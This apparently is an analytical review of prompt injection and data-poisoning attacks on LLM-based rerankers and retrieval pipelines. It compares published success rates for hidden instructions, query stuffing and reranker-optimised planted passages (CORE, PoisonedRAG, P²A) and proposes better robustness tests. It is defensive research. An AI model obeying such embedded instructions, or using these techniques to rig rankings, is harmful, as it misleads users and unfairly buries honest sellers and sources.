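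No seller could do this, because it would mean editing the listings of every other irrelevant product. Yin and colleagues say that such conditions are unlikely in practice. The pairwise, setwise and listwise trials are more realistic in this respect, because only one passage in each carried an instruction, and so is the Amazon test, in which only one product out of ten was altered. With an instruction that redefined relevance, that product rose from tenth place to about fourth on average, although only about 59 percent of products altered this way would have got through retrieval.

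### Front or back

When Qian and colleagues moved the relevance-redefining instruction from the end of the passage to the beginning, its success rate against Qwen3-32B in pairwise ranking fell from 95 to 59 percent. The replication found almost the same drop, to 58 percent. These results don't quite support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that an instruction works about equally well anywhere in a document.

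Most other models reacted about equally to both placements in pairwise ranking. Placement mattered more in setwise ranking. For most Qwen3 models, an instruction that redefined relevance had a success rate about 20 points higher at the back than at the front. For Gemma-3, the instruction that replaced the task had a success rate 10 to 20 points higher at the back.

The difference is clearer still in the quality of whole rankings. For 14 of the 15 models, instructions at the back did significantly more damage than instructions at the front, and the average gap in nDCG@10 was 0.11. In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.162 under the task-replacing instruction when the text was at the back and 0.517, slightly better than BM25, when it was at the front.

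A likely reason is that most language models read from left to right and give extra weight to the most recent text. But operators can't rely on this pattern, because Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked worse when the instruction redefining relevance came first.

### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

Both studies conclude that larger and more capable models are generally easier to manipulate, and the Gemma-3 results fit this fairly well. In pairwise trials, the 1B model followed the task-replacing instruction 16 percent of the time, the 4B model 61 percent, the 12B model 96 percent and the 27B model 99 percent. When the instruction redefined relevance instead, the rate rose to 92 percent for the 12B model but dropped to 71 percent for the 27B model.

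The Qwen3 family is much less orderly. These are the replication's pairwise results for instructions at the back of the passage, in percent.

| Instruction | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task replaced | 99.9 | 99.6 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Relevance redefined | 75.3 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 98.2 | 95.4 |

When the instruction replaced the task, the smallest model, at 0.6B, followed it most often. When the instruction redefined relevance, the 0.6B model followed it far more often than the next two larger models, and the rate then jumped to over 95 percent at 14B. A small model may sometimes fail to follow an instruction only because it can't interpret it. Applying a new definition of relevance to a comparison is harder than picking the passage with a marker. That would explain the jump between 8B and 14B, but not the result for 0.6B.

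The drop in nDCG across whole rankings is an even less direct measure of obedience, because a better ranker has more nDCG to lose. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B scored nearly the same under attack, 0.249 and 0.244, and the larger model lost about 1.5 times as much only because it started higher. Starting scores don't explain everything, since Llama-3.3-70B and the two largest Gemma models also finished lower than the small models. They seem to have obeyed more consistently, which in this test pushes more of the relevant passages out of the top ten.

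In another test by Qian and colleagues, however, the larger model was clearly more robust. They took ten queries on trending topics, such as a new phone and the Paris Olympics, and collected the top ten web pages from Google for each. They added an instruction that redefined relevance to the end of the page that Llama-3 had ranked last. Across 11 wordings of the ranking prompt, the page's position shifted by an average of 3.5 places with the 8B model and 1.5 places with the 70B model. The test was small, but it used real web pages that were much longer than the passages in the main experiment.

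The two studies suggest that open models from 2024 and 2025 with more than about 10 billion parameters nearly always obeyed these instructions in short passages. For smaller models, the results depended heavily on the model and the instruction. The evidence is too uneven to establish that more capable models are generally more vulnerable. There is also little evidence about the strongest commercial models, because GPT-4.1-mini was the only commercial model in either study.

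### Why Flan-T5 barely moved

The Flan-T5 models rarely followed the hidden instructions. Flan-T5-Large followed them in 3.2 percent of trials on average and Flan-T5-XL in 3.3 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 43.5 percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

These published averages don't cover the same formats. Flan-T5 gave no usable output in listwise ranking, with or without an attack, so its averages include only pairwise and setwise trials, and its resistance in listwise ranking is untested. The other models' averages include listwise trials, in which small models obeyed less often. Without those trials, Qwen3-0.6B's average rises to 70.2 percent and Qwen3-1.7B's to 56.4 percent, so the mismatch makes Flan-T5's advantage look smaller than it is.

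Low obedience can be a sign of a bad ranker. Gemma-3-1B obeyed in only 7.3 percent of pairwise and setwise trials, but it could hardly rank at all. Flan-T5-XL could rank as well as Llama-3.1-8B, with the same nDCG@10 of 0.695 without an attack, and the attack slightly improved its ranking. Perhaps the added text made the irrelevant passages look even less relevant.

Yin and colleagues credit Flan-T5's encoder-decoder architecture. Its encoder reads the whole input in both directions before the decoder writes the answer, so text at the end has no special weight. The other models in the study are decoder-only, so they process text strictly from left to right. Yin and colleagues add that T5's early training, in which it filled in missing stretches of text, may help it detect text that doesn't fit.

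Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them, because Flan-T5 differs from the other models in more than architecture. It dates from 2022 and was trained to follow instructions on a different, narrower set of tasks. A model that is worse at following new instructions would also obey fewer hidden ones. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require training both architectures on the same data.

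The study found that a mixture-of-experts architecture gave no protection. Qwen3-30B-A3B has this architecture and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It obeyed the hidden instructions in 85 percent of trials, about as often as the ordinary Qwen3-32B at 84 percent.

### Models that score one candidate at a time

Yin and colleagues left out pointwise rerankers, partly because the two instructions are meant to change how documents are compared. This is a large gap because many deployed rerankers are pointwise, but two other studies partly fill it.

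Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested monoT5, an encoder-decoder like Flan-T5 but trained for ranking. They inserted words from monoT5's input template and answers, not commands, up to five times per passage, and reranked the top 1,000 BM25 results. With the base-sized model on the 2019 queries, the most effective addition moved passages up an average of 64 places and raised 78 percent of them. BM25 was unaffected.

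An encoder-decoder reranker can be manipulated even if it ignores commands. MonoT5 differed from the decoder-only models in two ways. Additions at the start of a passage usually raised it in the ranking and additions at the end usually lowered it, and the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, was the hardest to manipulate. Most additions lowered passages slightly or left them in place in that version's rankings, although one ordinary word with a similar meaning still raised them by 42 places on average.

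Some of this effect was a reaction to odd text in general. As a control, Parry and colleagues inserted neutral strings of the same length, and some of these also raised passages, in one case by 111 places with the smallest model. They found a weaker effect on ELECTRA, a cross-encoder whose input contains no such template words.

General chat models have similar trouble when they judge passages one at a time. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tested models as substitutes for human relevance judges. Many of them labelled an irrelevant passage as relevant when it contained inserted instructions or just the query's words. Larger and more expensive models labelled passages more accurately overall. Pointwise scoring keeps an instruction in one candidate from affecting the other candidates' scores, but the model can still obey that instruction when it scores the candidate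 containing it.

### What newer models do in related tasks

Grading is close to pointwise ranking, since in both the model reads one document and scores it. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had several models grade 72 student papers and 72 research papers from 0 to 10, in about 40,000 trials. Some copies contained an instruction to award full marks, written as either a single sentence or a long, forceful paragraph.

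Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's rose too little to matter for a grade. Gemini 3 Pro gave the longer papers over 10 percentage points more when a long instruction was at the beginning or in the middle, but not when it was at the end. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave nearly 20 points more on average and reacted most to long instructions at the end. The most capable models were the hardest to manipulate here, which is the reverse of the pattern in the ranking studies.

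Across the three newer model families, scores rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points. That can change a ranking, though it would be negligible to a teacher grading work. On a 0-to-10 scale, it is about a quarter of a point, enough to lift a candidate with an average score of 6.0 above one with 6.2. The models mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4 percent of trials.

Other recent tests also found that some newer models resist hidden instructions much better, but results on the effect of model size conflict. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), hidden instructions in scientific papers hardly changed GPT-5.4's review scores, while several other models gave higher scores and softened their criticism. The wording of the instruction had more effect than its place in the paper. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the most robust when processing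 business documents. In one purchasing task, Claude Sonnet reported an instruction to change a price to one cent and used the real total of $11,040.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured how often models followed instructions embedded in text they were supposed to process. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 31 percent of cases, the larger Sonnet 4.6 in 18 percent and the still larger Opus 4.6 in 15 percent. GPT-5.4 did so in 26 percent and its smallest version in 27 percent. But in *INFUSE* (2026), which tested models as agents, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26 percent of cases and against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8 percent.

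Size alone therefore predicts little. How developers train a model to treat embedded instructions probably matters more, and that training has changed since GPT-4.1-mini. Today's best models would very likely obey the instructions of Qian and colleagues sometimes, but not 100 percent of the time. In one test, models from early 2026 still carried out 15 to 37 percent of embedded instructions, and the weakest models carried out more.

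### Rerankers that nobody seems to have tested

Even recent work on manipulated rankings has used older models. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of rewriting a product description or adding text to it. Its rankers were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and one cross-encoder, bge-reranker-v2-m3.

Current commercial rerankers have been tested for quality and cost. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, compared nine dedicated rerankers with 19 decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities instead of text. Cohere Rerank 4 Pro, Voyage Rerank 3 and the decision model Perplexity Decider v1.2 tied for the best average nDCG@10, at 0.540. Gruber did not test whether the models obey instructions hidden in candidates.

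Among dedicated rerankers, those that accept an instruction from the operator, such as Voyage's rerank-2.5, are probably the most at risk, because they are trained to let some text in the input change what counts as relevant. An instruction hidden in a document can't make a decision model write a different answer, but it could still shift the model's probabilities.

A candidate can also spoil a ranking without the reranker obeying any hidden instruction. In Gruber's results, when all candidates were in one request, Google's content filter blocked 6.8 percent of queries to Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidates, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent. The texts came from harmless public benchmarks. Each block or refusal lost the ranking for the whole query.

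Injection tests also seem not to have covered reasoning rerankers such as Rank1 and Rank-R1. Writing out its reasoning might help a model detect a sentence that doesn't belong in a product listing, or it might give the model more opportunity to justify obeying it. In the grading study, GPT-5.2 resisted about equally well with no reasoning and with a little, which supports neither possibility. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes TFRank, which learns to reason during training but gives its scores directly in use. Comparing it with a model that reasons every time would show whether any protection comes from the training or from the written reasoning.

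### A test that would settle it

The most useful experiment would take real candidate lists, alter one document in each, and give the same lists to current chat models, commercial rerankers, decision models and reasoning rerankers. It should record how often the altered document enters the top five or reaches first place, and whether the other candidates change order. It should also count unusable answers and refusals as results, since a shop still has to show something when its reranker fails.

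Each altered document would need to be compared with the original and with a version that has harmless text of the same length in the same place. Parry and colleagues' findings with neutral strings make the second comparison necessary. If harmless text raises a document almost as much as a command does, the reranker has a weakness other than obeying instructions.

The test would need many queries as well as many trials. Qian and colleagues drew each set of 4,096 trials from a few dozen queries, so the trials are far from independent. With 4,096 separate queries and no successes, an operator could be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.07 percent. A million searches that include a planted document could still produce up to about 700 successes.

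A test would need hidden instructions that vary in wording, length and placement, including some new ones. Qian and colleagues published theirs in 2025, so a model released since then may have learned in training to ignore those exact words but still obey the same request worded differently.

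## Do planted documents survive retrieval and reranking?

Many planted documents never reach the generator, because the retriever misses them or the reranker puts them too low. In a test of a full pipeline for Amazon product search, plain injected instructions got a product recommended in about 15 percent of trials, while the best attack succeeded in about 54 percent. Other experiments show that the reranker reduces an attack's success much less when the attacker writes with the reranker in mind.

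### Tests that leave out the search

In a frozen-context test, researchers fix the list of documents, alter one of them and give the list directly to the generator. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called CORE this way in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected the top ten Amazon results for each of 200 products in each of 15 categories, then added text to the tenth result. A language model wrote the text, either as a shopper's reasoning or as a customer review, and revised it based on the resulting rankings.

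GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 then ranked the ten products. The most effective style of added text put the altered product first in 80.3 percent of trials and in the top three in 86.6 percent. Without the added text, the success rate was zero.

This kind of test can overstate the danger because the added text also changes the retriever's input. A listing that ranked tenth before the change might rank fortieth afterwards, so the generator would never receive it. A reranker might also move it below the cut-off.

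Tests of whether planted documents cause false answers usually include a retriever but often no reranker. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that plants five texts per question among 2.68 million clean ones. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, the generator gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question.

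These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *SilentRetrieval* reran PoisonedRAG and found a success rate of 48.2 percent, even without a reranker. The rerun used one planted document per question and a smaller collection, and an answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged that it endorsed the false claim.

### Three conditions for success

Suppose the seller of the storage box from the earlier example wants the shop's assistant to recommend it to people looking for a water bottle. In the pipeline that Yin and colleagues built, the retriever has to include the box among ten candidates, the reranker has to place it in the top five, and the generator has to choose it as one of three recommendations. The box can't reach a later stage without passing the earlier ones, so

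P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(top five, if retrieved) × P(recommended, if in the top five)

If each of the three probabilities on the right is 70 percent, the seller succeeds only 34 percent of the time. An end-to-end test measures all three, because the researchers put the altered document into the collection, rebuild the search index and run the whole pipeline. A frozen-context test without a reranker effectively sets the first two to 100 percent.

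Retrieval alone can stop an attack completely. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues took 11 collections from the BEIR benchmark and, for each of 100 queries per collection, planted one document that contained only instructions. None of these documents reached the top five, because an order to ignore other information has little in common with a question about, say, travel expenses.

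But an attacker can often overcome this barrier. When Chang and colleagues added a short opening that a program had chosen to match the query, the same instructions reached the top five almost every time in most collections. The attack was harder where many genuine documents closely matched the query. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage's similarity to the query averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. These tests covered only vector retrieval, without a reranker or keyword search.

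Chang and colleagues also found that a test without retrieval can understate the danger. They gave an email assistant based on GPT-4o-mini a malicious email that told it to run a program. The assistant ran the program in 4 percent of trials when they put the email directly into the model's input, and in 26 percent when it had to find the email, with the added opening, through search. Perhaps the opening also made the email look more relevant to the assistant's task.

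A planted document that reaches the generator can still fail to change the answer. In *SilentRetrieval*, planted documents ranked in the retriever's top ten for 84.6 percent of NQ questions, but the generator's answer supported the false claim for only 57.5 percent. About 18 percent of the failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model answered from its training instead of the planted document.

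### Seven attacks on Amazon product search

Yin and colleagues tested 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with a vector retriever, using Qwen3-8B as both the listwise reranker and the generator. For each query, they altered the product that the reranker had ranked tenth. In a separate run, they altered the one it had ranked sixth, just below the cut-off. Neither product could have reached the generator without the change.

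Three of the seven attacks are the two styles of CORE and Qian and colleagues' instruction that redefines relevance. In a fourth, TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites a sales pitch or command based on how well the last version worked. The other three, SRP, RAF and STS, use a model's internal calculations to build a string of text, a method the next section explains.

The table shows success rates in percent for the tenth-ranked product, averaged over the two retrievers. In the tests with fixed candidates, the altered product always stayed among the ten candidates, whatever its new text.

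| Attack | Fixed candidates, no reranker: recommended | Fixed candidates, reranker: recommended | Full pipeline: retrieved | Full pipeline: in top five | Full pipeline: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning style | 30.5 | 49.5 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 |
| CORE, review style | 30.2 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 |
| TAP | 77.5 | 56.8 | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Plain instruction | 11.0 | 43.5 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
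| SRP | 1.2 | 2.3 | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| RAF | 2.2 | 1.8 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| STS | 1.0 | 1.3 | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

In Yin and colleagues' test, about 80 percent of the altered products survived retrieval. Those with plain instructions survived least often, because the instructions add text unrelated to the query. They still did far better than the instructions in Chang and colleagues' test, probably because Yin and colleagues attached them to real product listings that already matched the query fairly well.

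Plain instructions were also less effective at the reranker in the full pipeline. About a third of the products that carried one and survived retrieval reached the top five, compared with 69 percent with fixed candidates. Their position in the reranker's input may explain part of this difference. With fixed candidates, the altered product always came last, where instructions work better on Qwen3-8B. When Yin and colleagues moved the same products from tenth to sixth in the input, the share that the reranker placed in the top three fell from 66 to 31 percent. In the full pipeline, an altered product can arrive in any position.

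Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work. Their results support this for TAP, which succeeded 78 percent of the time when the products went straight to the generator and 40 percent in the full pipeline. When the generator received the target product, it recommended it about 94 percent of the time. TAP's text worked less well on the reranker, which often left the product below fifth place.

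CORE's reasoning style, by contrast, succeeded more often in the full pipeline (54 percent of trials) than without a reranker (31 percent). So the extra stages can't explain why the rate is so far below the 87 percent that Jin and colleagues reported for a place in the top three. The models are a more likely cause. Jin and colleagues used large commercial models to write the text and rank the products, while Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for both. The two groups also tested different products and gave the generator different prompts.

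The three gradient-based methods succeeded in only 1 to 2 percent of trials even when the altered product went straight to the generator, although Yin and colleagues had optimised the text against the same model. Retrieval and reranking therefore don't explain the failure of these methods either.

An attack succeeds much more often when the product starts just below the cut-off. For the sixth-ranked product, CORE's reasoning style succeeded in about 70 percent of trials, TAP in 56 percent and plain instructions in 29 percent. The gradient-based methods succeeded in less than 5 percent.

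These rates may not carry over to a live shop. The pipeline used only titles and bullet points, without evidence such as ratings and sales. Yin and colleagues also chose Qwen3-8B partly because it is easy to manipulate, and a newer model might be harder to manipulate.

### Why the best attack gains from retrieval

CORE's reasoning style reads like a buying guide, repeating the shopper's query several times as it discusses what to look for and why this product is the best choice. The repetition helps the listing match the query in both keyword and vector search, so text the attacker wrote for the generator also helps the product get retrieved.

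The effect was larger with the vector retriever. It found 98.5 percent of these listings, while BM25 found 91 percent. The generator recommended 59 percent of them with the vector retriever and 48 percent with BM25. On the 55 queries that Yin and colleagues ran with both retrievers, the altered product finished about 2.2 places higher with the vector retriever. One possible reason is that BM25 limits how much a document can gain from repeated words and extra length, and a vector retriever has no explicit equivalent.

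The storage box's seller could therefore gain a lot from a few paragraphs about choosing a 24-ounce plastic water bottle, without giving the model any commands. Yin and colleagues did not compare CORE with an ordinary buying guide of the same length, so it's unclear how much of its success comes from manipulation and how much from repeating the query.

### What a reranker trained on honest documents removes

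Yang and colleagues tested attacks meant instead to make the generator give a false answer to a factual question. They planted five documents for each of 500 NQ questions. A vector retriever, Contriever, picked 100 candidates, and a cross-encoder chose five of them for the generator. The researchers had trained the cross-encoder on 1,000 other questions, with correct passages as positive examples and irrelevant passages from the search results as negative ones.

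Yang and colleagues also added the question to every candidate before reranking, so that planted documents gained nothing by repeating it. An operator could do the same in a live system, since the user's question is available by then, but ordinary reranking doesn't include this step. Yang and colleagues compared a system with both the reranker and the added question to one with neither, so their results don't show how much an ordinary reranker would achieve on its own.

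The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer. The last two rows show attacks that Yang and colleagues designed to get past a reranker.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| False article, not written for retrieval | 37.0 | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 72.6 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
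| PoisonedRAG, full access to the retriever | 44.2 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 85.0 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| P²A, no access to the reranker | 91.8 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| P³A, full access to the reranker | 82.2 | 72.2 | 71.0 |

With MiniLM, almost no documents planted for plain prompt injection reached the generator. Yang and colleagues' retrieval scores imply that planted documents took only two of the 2,500 places in its input. The attack still succeeded on 2.4 percent of questions, or 12 in all, so the generator must have given the attacker's answer to at least ten of them without seeing a planted document. On MS MARCO, the success rate was 4.8 percent even though no planted document reached the generator. A success rate of a few percent in these tests may therefore mean that the attack had no effect.

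The reranker was much less effective against false text that reads naturally. The ordinary false article contains neither an instruction nor a copy of the question, and MiniLM lowered its success rate by only nine points. CorruptRAG's fixed template almost stopped working, but the version rewritten by a language model still succeeded for 27 percent of questions. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that a cross-encoder detects text that doesn't belong.

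The protection also depended on the retriever. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, plain prompt injection succeeded in 10.4 percent of cases when Contriever retrieved the documents and MiniLM reranked them. When ANCE, another vector retriever, replaced Contriever, it succeeded in 64 percent. ANCE may have found fewer legitimate passages that MiniLM could rank above the planted ones, although Yang and colleagues don't test this. A reranker that filters out injected instructions with one retriever may therefore fail to do so with another.

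### Attacks written with the reranker in mind

Yang and colleagues' own attacks show how much an attacker can recover. In P²A, a language model writes a confident, focused passage around the false answer, and the attacker needs no access to the search system. P³A then alters about 1 percent of the passage's characters to raise its score on a reranker the attacker can run. On NQ with MiniLM, P²A reached 63.0 percent and P³A reached 72.2 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the best earlier attack.

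The reranker still gave some protection, since P²A succeeded in 91.8 percent of cases without it. The attacks succeeded less often on MS MARCO, in 40.6 and 53.0 percent of cases. With only one planted document per question, P³A succeeded in 58.6 percent of cases on NQ and 31.6 percent on MS MARCO.

The attack's success also depends on which model generates the answers. With the same documents and reranker, P²A succeeded in 67.8 percent of cases on NQ when Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter version generated the answers, and in 46.8 percent when the 14-billion-parameter version did.

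In *SilentRetrieval*, reranking reduced the attack's success much less than it did for the older attacks in Yang and colleagues' test. The attack takes a real passage that the retriever ranks first for the question, edits it, and adds a sentence containing the false claim, so most of the text is still on topic. A MiniLM reranker lowered the success rate from 57.5 to 46.8 percent, and using the reranker with combined keyword and vector search lowered it to 41.5 percent.

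When the attack also optimised the text for the reranker, these rates rose again to 51.2 and 44.1 percent. Larger rerankers kept more planted documents out of the top ten. Planted documents reached the top ten for 73.2 percent of questions with the smallest MiniLM, compared with 68.9 percent with a larger MiniLM and 68.4 percent with monoT5. But the attack optimised for the reranker was tested only on the smallest model, so it is unclear whether the larger ones would keep their advantage against it.

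Many systems also split long documents into short chunks before indexing them. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added chunking and a reranker to a simple pipeline. With GPT-4o as the generator, PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ fell from 88 to 13 percent. Joint-GCG, which optimises text for both the retriever and the generator, fell from 94 to 32 percent. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for the full pipeline stayed at 92 percent.

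Nie and colleagues did not report these falls separately for chunking and reranking, but they tested which parts of their own attack mattered. Its success rate fell to 56 percent when they stopped optimising it for the reranker, and further, to 43 percent, when they stopped keeping each chunk closely related to the question. Splitting a document can separate the false answer from the words that match the question, so chunking may account for a large part of the drop in the older attacks.

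### Why reranking helps some attacks and blocks others

With fixed candidates, adding a reranker raised the average success rate of the seven Amazon attacks by 16.5 points when the generator still received all ten products. Passing on only the top five reduced this gain by 4.6 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every attack in the table became less successful after reranking. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

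| | Yin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-8B, a general model that orders a list | MiniLM or ELECTRA, small models trained to score each candidate |
| Attacker's goal | A recommendation for an existing product | A false answer to a factual question |
| Starting rank | Last of ten | Usually near the top |
| Altered or planted documents per query | One | Five |
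| Cut-off | Top 5 of 10 | Top 5 of 100 |

The difference in starting rank could alone produce much of the conflict between the two experiments. A product in tenth place can only stay there or move up, and the generator tends to favour products near the start of its input. In Yang and colleagues' test, PoisonedRAG's documents already held about 91 percent of the top five places before reranking, so reranking could lower their share much more than it could raise it. A reranker that shuffled the candidates at random would help the average product attack and hurt the average PoisonedRAG attack.

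The cut-offs also give an attacker very different odds. After a random shuffle, the tenth product would reach the top five half of the time, while at least one of five planted documents among 100 candidates would do so only 23 percent of the time. In Yang and colleagues' other results, the success rate of P²A rose from 63.0 to 76.4 percent when the retriever passed on 40 candidates instead of 100. When the reranker kept only one document instead of five, the rate fell to 40.2 percent.

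But the type of reranker probably matters too. With fixed candidates, Qwen3-8B put products with a plain instruction in the top five 69 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In Yang and colleagues' test, planted documents would have received 125 of the generator's places (5 percent) by chance, but MiniLM gave only two to injected instructions. Qwen3-8B can treat an instruction as part of its task, whereas MiniLM scores it as text that doesn't answer the question.

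How much competition a planted document faces depends on the attacker's goal. A factual question usually has genuine passages that state the correct answer, and Yang and colleagues trained their reranker to find them. A search for a water bottle has many acceptable results, and sales talk is normal in product listings. A reranker should therefore be less likely to reject a promotional paragraph in a product listing than a misplaced command in an encyclopedia article.

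### How to separate the causes

An experiment could compare Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which is the same size and from the same family but scores one candidate at a time. Both would rerank the same lists of 10 and 100 candidates and keep five. Half of the queries would be product searches and half factual questions. The planted document would start near the top of some lists and near the bottom of others.

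Each planted document would need three versions: one with a plain instruction, one with a fluent passage written to rank highly, and one with harmless text of the same length. The researchers should run each factual question with and without its text added to every candidate. They should also rebuild the index and run the full pipeline for each version, and report separately how often the document was retrieved, reached the top five and changed the answer.

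If both rerankers raise documents from the bottom and lower them from the top, the conflict comes mainly from the starting ranks. If plain instructions succeed with Qwen3-8B and fail with Qwen3-Reranker from the same starting rank and cut-off, the type of reranker matters as well. The existing results suggest that both matter, and that the type of reranker matters more for plain instructions than for fluent text. CORE worked against a general model, and P²A worked against two small cross-encoders, with text that looked like a good answer to the query.

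## Can a reranker tell relevance from text written to look relevant?

A reranker often can't tell relevant text from text written to look relevant. Small rerankers sometimes rank an unrelated passage first because someone has added the query to it. This trick doesn't work on some stronger general models, but more carefully written text can still move up the ranking. A false passage that reads like a direct answer may even get a top score from a reranker that is working as intended.

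### Adding the query to an irrelevant passage

The old web trick of keyword stuffing also works on some language models. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* tested it on nine models. The models graded the relevance of passages, as some pointwise rerankers do, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). For each of 53 queries, the researchers strung together 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. All of these passages deserved a 0, but GPT-4, given a short prompt, graded about 26 percent of them 3. GPT-4o was much less susceptible.

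The researchers also added queries to real passages that both the model and human judges had rejected. GPT-4 accepted more of these than of the random-word passages, but usually gave them only a 1, for "related". Inserting a sentence claiming the passage was perfectly relevant worked less well than inserting the query. The larger models, except Cohere's Command-R+, correctly gave a 0 to random words with such a claim.

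Tamber and Lin (2025) ran a similar test on dedicated rerankers in *Illusions of Relevance*. For each of the 97 queries in TREC DL 2019 and 2020, they took five random passages and put the query at the start of each one to three times. The rerankers then ranked each altered passage against the top 100 BM25 results. The table shows how often the altered passages ranked well, in percent.

| Reranker | First place, query added once | First place, added three times | Top five, added once | Top five, added three times |
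|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 13.0 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 50.9 |
| monoT5-base | 7.6 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 61.2 |
| monoT5-large | 4.5 | 27.2 | 25.6 | 57.1 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 42.5 |

If a system passes the top five documents to its generator, adding three copies of the query to an unrelated passage gets it past monoT5-base more than half the time. The larger monoT5 is hardly any safer. Placement matters a great deal, since a single copy at the end of the passage got it into monoT5-base's top five only 3.7 percent of the time.

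Tamber and Lin had two general models grade the same passages. GPT-4o never gave a 2 or a 3, and Llama-3.1-8B gave one of those grades at most 2.9 percent of the time, even when the passages were scrambled words.

In later tests, some general models still had this problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, put the query in front of irrelevant passages and had four small open models grade them. Gemma-3-4B graded most of the passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B were fairly robust. In a preliminary study, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, counted how often a model graded a passage higher than people had. Adding the query raised that rate from 22 to 27 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26 to 38 percent for Qwen3-32B. (The paper's text gives lower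 starting rates, 19 and 23 percent, which would make the effect larger.) Adding the query in Vietnamese also raised the rates, to 31 and 36 percent.

Rerankers differ in how well they resist text written to look relevant, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicts this well. An operator can test its own reranker in an afternoon by adding typical queries to irrelevant documents and checking whether those documents rank higher.

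### An unrelated message inside a good passage

A writer can also start with a passage that answers the query and insert other text, such as an advertisement. Tamber and Lin took the passage each reranker ranked highest for a query and added one random sentence to a copy. The altered copy seems to have been ranked alongside the original, so it could come first only by outranking it. With the sentence at the end, monoT5-base ranked the copy first in 16.7 percent of trials and in the top five in 96.9 percent.

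GPT-4o, which had been almost immune to stuffing, did badly here. It gave a 3 to 53.2 percent of the altered passages when the random sentence came first, and to 30.6 percent when it came last. Tamber and Lin also count a 2 as a success for the attacker, which brings GPT-4o's failure rate to about 98 percent. That seems too strict. Only the 3s are clear mistakes, because the scale defines a 2 as a passage whose answer may be unclear or surrounded by extraneous material, which describes these passages well.

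The content of the extra sentence made surprisingly little difference. When Tamber and Lin used hateful sentences, GPT-4o gave 41.4 percent of the passages a 3, compared with 63.1 percent for neutral sentences of similar length. The four dedicated rerankers put the hateful versions in the top five slightly more often than the neutral ones. A high relevance score is therefore a poor guide to whether the rest of a passage is fit to show anyone.

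### More than word matching

Language-model rerankers do more than count words. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) compared their choices with those of BM25, a word-based ranking method, and found that the rerankers' picks covered fewer of the query's words than BM25's did, though more than a random selection.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) disputes that query words cause most false positives. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in their top 100 but people had judged irrelevant. The model wrongly judged about 70 percent of them relevant. Yet the probability of relevance it gave an article correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with the article's BM25 score, which is based on matching query words.

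This evidence is weaker than it looks, because search systems had already ranked these articles highly. Most of them probably shared many words with the query, and a correlation is hard to detect when the articles differ so little. The evidence also doesn't show what happens when someone adds query words on purpose. In the nine-model study, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80 percent of the query's words on average, compared with 69 percent for those it rightly rejected. Matching words seem to be one of several influences on relevance judgments.

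Comparing passages helps somewhat. Yu and colleagues gave their four models pairs of passages that people had graded differently, showing each pair in both orders. The models chose the lower-graded passage both times in only 4 to 10 percent of pairs. Much more often, in 24 to 45 percent of pairs, their choice changed when the order changed.

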